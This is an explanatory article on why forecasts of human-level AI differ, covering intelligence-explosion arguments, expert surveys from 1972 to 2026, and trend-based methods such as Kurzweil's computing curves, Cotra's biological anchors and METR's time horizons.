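# Why experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive

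## What the two sides claim, and what "black box" means in their dispute

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and novelists have been predicting when it will arrive for more than sixty years, and they still disagree. Some researchers expect it within a few years. Others expect it late in this century, believe it will never arrive, or think nobody can predict the date.

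In this dispute, a proponent thinks human-level AI is likely soon, while a skeptic thinks that it is far off or impossible, or that its arrival can't be dated. Neither term implies a view about whether it would be good or bad. The statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge both count as proponents, though Good thought human survival depended on building such machines early and Vinge thought they might make people extinct.

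### Good's argument and Vinge's sequence

A machine that is good enough can design a better one, wrote Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, and at that point an "explosion" follows. The version that later writers cite comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
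2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He also thought it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That date does not follow from the argument, because the four steps concern only what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists. A person could accept all four and still expect the machine in the year 2500.

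Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put the idea into a sequence with dates. If people can build a machine that equals human intelligence, he saw little doubt that they could build a superior one shortly afterwards. Superior intelligence would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, over shorter and shorter intervals. The outcome would be a world for which "our models must be discarded". So: human-level AI, then self-improvement, then a transformed world. (Vinge allowed other ways in, such as computer networks that "wake up", interfaces that make their users superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.)

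Two terms from this sequence recur throughout the debate. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement.

A person can accept one step of the sequence and reject the next. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rebuilt Good's argument from three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. The third is that superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies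 (IEET) that Chalmers would not define his three levels and that this qualification covered anything that might get in the way. The published paper answers most of this by defining the levels and limiting defeaters to things like disaster, disinclination and deliberate prevention. But the argument still depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure.

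Someone can accept that AI will reach human-level intelligence without accepting that it will go further. Chalmers's example is brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain's internal processes. Past a certain point, a more faithful copy of a human brain is no smarter. He makes the same point about sexual reproduction, since better sex does not produce smarter babies.

Someone can also accept that machines could become more intelligent than any human and still deny that an intelligence explosion would follow. Good's reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the returns halve, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Recursive self-improvement would continue forever, with every machine more intelligent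 than its maker, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers replies that the thesis only needs to hold for one class of systems, over perhaps a hundred steps. That is enough to make the argument logically sound, but whether any real class of systems behaves that way is an empirical question that the argument cannot settle.

Later writers have divided the self-improvement step further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production. Better software alone might be enough for an explosion, or it might also take better chips or even new factories. Writers also disagree about how sudden and how local the growth would be, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debate at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

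### Three claims that share the word "singularity"

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mash separate theses into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three, each with a modest and a strong form.

*Accelerating change* is the thesis that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, the thesis is also that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when AI will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

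The *event horizon* is Vinge's thesis, and the original meaning of the word. Minds smarter than human ones would make the future different in kind. In the strong form, nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. (To know where a chess computer will move, you have to play at its level.)

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's thesis, shared by Yudkowsky, that smarter minds make still smarter minds. In its strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The halving series above does not meet this condition.

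The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what the event horizon makes unpredictable, and assuming a pace that the intelligence explosion would disrupt. Vinge used all three ideas within a few paragraphs and mostly avoided the contradiction, because he extended the hardware curve only as far as the first superhuman intelligence and stopped predicting there.

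"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense. Chalmers cites an early argument by Yudkowsky in which AI researchers run on the computers they are speeding up. Their first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and few people in the dispute rely on it. The term "singularity", used without qualification, is best kept for the broad claim in Vinge's sequence that AI able to improve itself would transform the world beyond prediction.

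### Who counts as a skeptic

Besides Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, the proponents include Yudkowsky, who in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021 and later withdrew the estimate. A current proponent is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He said in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked. In January 2026 he predicted that models would perform at Nobel laureate level in several fields within one to two years.

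Skeptics agree on much less. Some hold that human-level AI is impossible. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match a human mind, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that Good's argument does not require a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain exploits unusual quantum processes, and Dreyfus allowed that it may work by processes below the level of symbols and rules, as connectionist networks do. In either case, people might build a machine that works the same way. That leaves only the view that the mind depends on something nonmechanical that no one can reproduce. Chalmers doubts this but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

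People often include John Searle in this group, but his argument does not address timing. He argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack a mind, which could be true even if a machine did everybody's job next year. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) accordingly define intelligence as efficiency in achieving goals across many domains, which leaves out consciousness.

Other skeptics think human-level AI is possible but far off. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

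A larger group today thinks the present method will not reach human-level AI without new ideas. Sarma and colleagues treat the computer scientist Yann LeCun as the clearest example. He holds that language models that predict the next word lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer, which is a less skeptical forecast than his reputation suggests. The critic Gary Marcus has deeper doubts about the whole approach.

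The last position is "soon, but slow to matter". Sarma and colleagues separate three events: a capability exists in a laboratory, then people put it to work, then it measurably changes economies and societies. Someone can expect the laboratory result early and the economic change in the 2040s or later, because factories, regulations and organisations take time to adjust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is "normal technology", are usually cited on these obstacles. Evidence of fast progress in the laboratory does not refute their argument, because the argument does not depend on that progress being slow.

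### What a forecast is

A forecast is better read as a probability distribution than as a single year. The distribution divides 100% probability among all the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. The median year is the one by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. The tails are the probabilities at the early and late ends.

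Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he put the chance of its arrival before 2100 at somewhat more than one-half. Suppose, for illustration, that this means 15% before 2040 and 55% before 2100, which leaves 45% for later or never. If the 40% between 2040 and 2100 is spread evenly, his median year is about 2092. Arrival before 2040 would surprise a forecaster with these odds but would not prove him wrong, since he gave it a 15% chance. Someone who thinks there is only a 40% chance that human-level AI will ever arrive has no median year, so a list of medians leaves that person out.

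Vinge's distribution had a different shape, with most of the probability between 2005 and 2030. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before or after that period.

People arrive at these numbers by taking an outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases (its reference class), or an inside view, which means judging it by its own details. Charles Platt took an outside view when, as Vinge reports, he pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge responded by naming calendar years, so that the deadline of his own thirty-year forecast could not keep moving later.

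Electricity illustrates how the two views differ. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after its first adoption. If electrification is the reference class, AI should also take decades to matter. Sarma and colleagues object that software reaches users through the internet almost at once, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that capable AI might help with its own deployment. The objection has force, but the delay with electricity came between adoption and productivity gains, so early adoption of AI may not bring early gains. The objection also exposes a weakness of the outside view, since deciding which cases are similar requires looking at their details. For this kind of skeptic, whether AI will spread like electric motors or like software is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their mind on the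 main question.

### Three uses of "black box"

Engineers call a device a black box when they know what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Writers on AI timing use the phrase, or the idea behind it, for three different things. The division below is a nonstandard way of sorting their arguments, and none of the disputants quoted here draws it in this form.

A *black-box forecast* is a prediction from past inputs and outputs, without a model of how the inputs produce the outputs. One example uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, AI agents could carry out weeklong projects by the late 2020s. Forecasters can extend this trend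 without knowing why the horizon grows, but for the same reason they can't tell from it whether a plateau is coming. The opposite of a black-box forecast is a mechanism argument, a prediction from an account of how the result would come about or what would block it. For example, Chalmers dismissed forecasts based on hardware in 2010, arguing that the bottleneck was software and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

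An *opaque machine* is one that people build without understanding how it works. Good (1962) already thought that programming alone might not be enough, and that a machine might need random-looking networks resembling those of the brain. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that designers need to understand more about the brain or about thought, but then predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, whose behaviour his theory would explain only in part. The novelist Stanisław Lem extended the idea to people. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* quotes his line "We ourselves are such 'black boxes'". His reason was that the brain enables our actions while its workings stay hidden from us.

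An *unexplained step* is a gap in an argument that is labeled with a word such as "insight" or "breakthrough". In this debate, a breakthrough is a discovery that progress depends on but whose content is not yet known. The Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that "will require new insight". It did not claim to know when the intelligence explosion would come, which fit its view, because an insight with unknown content has no obvious date. Skeptics also rely on unexplained steps. Researchers who say that deep learning needs something more expect human-level AI anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, and much of that spread is disagreement about how long an unknown discovery will take.

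People often answer an objection about one of these with a point about another. For example, a skeptic may say that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it. Chalmers replies that evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding or forethought, so an opaque machine is possible in principle. But evolution is much less help if the skeptic was asking what the missing insight is and when to expect it, because evolution needed no insight and took hundreds of millions of years.

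## How far apart the forecasts are, and how much depends on the question

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long computers would take to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Almost nobody expected it within ten years. About 17% chose 20 years, 19% chose 50, and 25% chose more than 50. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites both polls and reports a larger, newer one.

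### A median of 2040 and a mean of 2081

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The questionnaire used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", because the phrase "human-level intelligence" tends to provoke resistance. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine, assuming that no major disruption stopped science.

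The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the 50% date, the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, was 153 years. Answers could fall much further above the median than below it, because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. With 163 numerical answers, one person switching from 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years and barely change the median. The 153 years therefore partly reflect a few extremely late answers. However, the averages leave out the people who ticked "never", seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date.

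The pooled median also depends on who replied. Among the AGI conference-goers, a group committed to building general AI, 65% answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median for the 50% date was 2040, the same as the pooled median. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Still, the group medians were at most ten years apart, while the standard deviations within groups ran from 110 to 200 years, so a person's group was a poor guide to the date they would give.

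### From 45 years away to 18

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the work, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have barely changed, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so rewording can't by itself explain why the forecast dates differ from one survey to another.

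AI Impacts also uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defines it much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people adopt, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the point. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called this a very high bar because "every task" includes physical as well as intellectual work. A machine that could do everything a lawyer or a mathematician does would still fall short if it could not repair a roof.

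The year by which the combined forecast reached 50% was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The forecast dates were 45, 37, 24 and 18 years away when the surveys were taken. Even the small change between 2016 and 2022 brought the event about eight years closer, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out, because six years had passed. The shrinking distances do not fit the pattern Müller and Bostrom had warned of, in which AI predictions tend to land about 25 years ahead no matter when one asks.

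Each combined forecast covers a wide range of dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers collectively gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old by the time they appeared. The median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind, but Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost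 everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

### Tasks, occupations and years

AI Impacts asked some of its respondents about "every task" and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, according to a LessWrong post, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The second group gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2164 in the 2022 survey, by 2116 in 2023 and by 2098 in 2024. Those dates were 105, 69 and 56 years later than the ones for "every task".

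The order of the two dates is as odd as the size of the gap between them. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent, but the two groups' answers make little sense together.

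Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. This fits the question badly, since AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and phrasing contribute. Respondents may read "task" and picture a neat exercise of the kind AI already does well, but read "occupation" and picture a surgeon or a head teacher. Anyone who quotes 2042 or 2098 as what AI researchers expect is giving only one of two answers, which are 56 years apart.

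Forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the probability or the time. Müller and Bostrom fixed the probability and asked for a year, such as the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. For the step from there to something far beyond human performance, they fixed the time and asked for a probability instead. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30. Someone with a settled view would describe the same distribution either way, but most people's views aren't that settled. A person who answers "2045" when asked for the 50% year might give only a 35% chance when asked how likely arrival is by 2045.

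AI Impacts has used both forms, and Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the forecast date by 10 to 15 years even within a single definition. That is two or three times the change in the headline date between 2023 and 2024. Comparing a survey with its own earlier rounds is safer than comparing it with someone else's survey, and across those rounds the forecast dates have become earlier under both wordings.

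### The forecasts of 2026

The most careful recent panel has one of the later medians. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

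Those years apply only if the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). The experts put the conditional chance at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so it reaches 62.5% about halfway between those years, in about 2057. This is an approximation, because a panel's medians do not combine exactly. The condition alone makes the forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

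Forecasters who volunteer their own dates tend to give earlier ones. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", each with at least 1,800 forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop, has a median of 2030 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", according to *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought. Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with others, and readers often assume that 2027 is his median. As Todd points out, the scenario followed the authors' mode, the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median.

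In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He separately estimates the delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, which he thinks is as likely as not to last under ten years.

Cybernews conducted the newest poll, surveying 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it could not be achieved. The median answer therefore falls in the three-to-five-year group. The sample is small, and Cybernews used a less demanding definition of AGI than the Forecasting Research Institute did. It required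 AI to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at the level of a well-trained person.

| Who | Date asked | Event defined | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Machine does most human professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
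| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation becomes automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
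| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |

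The last column mixes several kinds of median. Müller and Bostrom, like Cybernews, took the middle answer among respondents. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The Kokotajlo and Alexander figures are each the median of one person's distribution.

### Wide ranges, overlapping

Ord thinks it is a mistake to frame the debate as "short" against "long" timelines, because careful forecasters on both sides have very wide ranges. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of his distribution, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term, which gives a 28% chance during the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still.

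Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. The research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. So when one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely, they may be describing different parts of the same distribution. Ord says both statements are true of his own distribution.

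An example shows how much two such forecasters can share. Suppose that Early and Late, both invented, forecast the same event in 2026.

- Early gives 50% to the years up to the end of 2030, 30% to 2031–2045, 10% to 2046–2060, and 10% to later or never.
- Late gives 15%, 35%, 25% and 25% to the same periods.

Their medians are 2030 and 2045, 15 years apart. Adding the smaller of the two numbers in each period (15 + 30 + 10 + 10) shows that they place 65% of their probability in the same periods. At this level of detail, they disagree only about whether the remaining 35% belongs before 2031 or after.

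Early gave a 50% chance that 2030 would pass without the event, and Late gave 85%. If it does, someone who had trusted them equally should put 63% on Late's distribution, since 85 ÷ (85 + 50) is 0.63. This favors Late only modestly. If the event had happened by then, the same calculation would have put 77% on Early's. With the probability spread evenly inside each period, 2030 passing without the event also moves Early's median to 2043 and Late's to 2050. The gap shrinks from 15 years to seven, although both have learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

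The disagreement matters even though the forecasts overlap. Early gives the event a probability of happening in the first five years that is more than three times Late's, and anyone choosing a degree or writing a law has particular reason to care about those years.

Ord also argues that the disagreement is itself a reason for everyone to hold a broad distribution. A narrow forecast gives almost no weight to well-informed people who disagree, and in a dispute between equals the other person is right about half the time. This argument is persuasive as long as the disputants really are equals. Someone who thinks one camp's method cannot work has a reason to discount its forecasts, and that reason has to be examined on its merits.

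Not every forecaster gives a broad range of dates. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Changing the emphasis can't reconcile that with Ord's forecast, which gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

### Disagreement with the definition held fixed

Ord also reports a median of 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, which is 15 years later than Kokotajlo's 2030. But Erdil's date is for the full automation of remote work. If that means AI able to do all remote work, Kokotajlo's event is probably at least as hard to reach, and the true gap could be more than 15 years. If it means that employers have handed the work over to AI, some of the gap is the time adoption takes. In 2023 both men answered the same question, about AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their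 medians were still very different. Their forecasts have since moved towards each other, and the two have also discussed their disagreement in person.

The same thing happens in larger groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic's staff and American adults answered the same questions. 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff know more about AI but also work for a company that sells it, so the comparison can't show which group is right. The two groups differed much more over what AI will be able to do than over what the consequences would be. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

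Differences in expertise explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. People can also disagree when they share a written definition. All 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll had the same definition of AGI, but more than a fifth thought it had already been met while others expected to wait years. Ord compares this to walking up into a cloud. The cloud has a clear edge when seen from the valley, but hikers who have reached the mist can argue about whether they are inside it.

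Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast similar events, so comparing them gives a rough measure of the disagreement that remains when the questions are similar. Kokotajlo gives a 76% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before early 2037. The median expert on the panel gives about 20% by 2039 (a quarter of the 80% chance of arrival before 2100). The panel's event also requires that the system be on sale, that its cost stay under the cap, and that most of the panel agree that it qualifies. Those requirements would have to add about two decades to account for the difference between the medians.

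## Predicting from trends without a mechanism

To make a black-box forecast of human-level AI, a forecaster chooses a quantity with a long record, such as how many operations a computer performs per second, and fits a curve to the record. They then choose the level that would count as human and read off the year the curve reaches it. Robin Hanson's forecasts from the history of economic growth work the same way. The method doesn't require a theory of intelligence, so it appeals to people who doubt that such a theory is coming.

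Debates about these forecasts usually start with whether the trend will slow down, speed up or stop. In the best-known cases, choosing the level that counts as human-level AI has caused at least as many problems.

### Kurzweil's computing curves

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second. He combined this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict human-level AI in 2029. This summary comes from Erdil's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*.

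A forecaster using this method could badly misjudge the brain's computing power and still predict the right generation. If computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or five to seven years. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a figure of 10^13 operations per second, a thousand times lower than Kurzweil's, which makes the date 15 to 20 years earlier.

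But Moravec's own forecast failed for a different reason. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he projected that computers would perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. He estimated that this would match a brain, so he expected human-level AI around then. Computers reached that speed on time, but human-level AI didn't follow because researchers didn't know what program to run. Chalmers made the same complaint about hardware forecasts.

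### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that tried to fill this gap. She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation had four inputs:

- *The computation that training would take with the methods of 2020.* Cotra took several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. At 10^15 operations per second for about a billion seconds, that makes 10^24 operations. The highest, about 10^41, was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Other anchors used the size of the genome, or a brain-sized neural network trained on tasks of various lengths. She gave each anchor a weight.
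- *Algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation required.
- *The price of computation.*
- *The largest sum anyone would spend on one training run.*

The result was a distribution with a median around 2050.

Many of the people who once relied on that date now think it is much too late, and the usual explanation is algorithmic progress. An example with invented round numbers shows how much the rate of that progress can matter. Suppose that in 2020 the training run needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford, a gap of 20 doublings. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, budgets double every two years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years. Together these trends close the gap by 1.3 doublings per year, so the run becomes affordable after about 15 years. If algorithms instead halve the requirement every eight months,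 it becomes affordable after about eight years.

Scott Alexander later reviewed the forecast and thinks Cotra's other parameters were more or less right. She based her estimate of algorithmic progress on the only study that existed at the time, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, and rounded its figure down. The study's figure was far too low, so rounding up would not have corrected the forecast.

Others suspect that if Cotra had got this parameter right, she would have set another one differently and reached a similar date. A date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020, and someone choosing many inputs for a model can drift towards a respectable answer without meaning to deceive anyone. They note that Cotra later shortened her median timeline to about 2040 by making about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that she had only one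 study to go on, so she had little freedom to pick another number. That is a fair defence of this parameter, but the later changes suggest that the rest of the model left more room for judgement than its arithmetic implied.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked this whole family of forecasts in an invented conversation between Moravec and himself, set in 1988. He accepts that human-level AI will come eventually. His target is the date, which he says depends on three factors:

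- how much computing power is available over time, which people can graph;
- how much people know about minds and algorithms, which is much harder to quantify;
- the function that gives the computing power needed at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

Suppose that computers match a brain's speed in 2010 and double in power every 18 months, while researchers' understanding of minds stays the same. If researchers understand so little that they need a million times the brain's computation, they must wait another 20 doublings, until 2040, to build human-level AI. If they understand enough to need only a thousandth of the brain's computation, they could have built it in about 1995. The computing trend is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't work out the date from even an accurate trend alone.

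Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joking law that "the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by 1 point" every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth would end without knowing today's minimum.

He also argues that a good enough designer could build human-level AI that uses fewer operations than a brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A fast chip can imitate this slow parallel work by doing the steps one after another, but slow parallel hardware can't in general imitate a long chain of fast steps.

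Cotra's defenders reply that she did not claim to know the function. Her anchors run from 10^24 to 10^41 operations, and spreading probability across that range expresses her uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, said he used the report to set rough bounds on the date rather than to estimate it precisely.

This works for a loose claim, such as that transformative AI is more likely than not this century, but it works less well for a median date. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, and nothing in biology determines how much weight each deserves. Cotra's largest known error also concerned algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky's argument would lead one to look for errors there, because algorithmic progress measures how fast knowledge improves.

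### METR's time horizon

The quantity most people now extrapolate is the time horizon, which measures what AI can do instead of the computing power behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and, for most tasks, uses an average of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success changes as tasks get longer, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

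The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI runs. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, so the agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

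An engineer's review of METR's original paper, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, reports that GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 50 minutes, and o3 had nearly two hours.

Time horizons partly avoid Yudkowsky's objection. A horizon already reflects both the computing power and the knowledge that went into a system, so forecasters don't have to predict them separately. But they still have to say how long a horizon human-level AI would have, which is another form of his unknown function.

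Take one month of work, 167 hours, as the level. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, because 12 × 2^3.8 is about 167. The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Basis | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 estimate | January 2027 |
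| Four months | Rate in recent news coverage | May 2027 |
| 129 days | Models since 2023, corrected estimate | June 2027 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019, January 2026 estimate | February 2028 |

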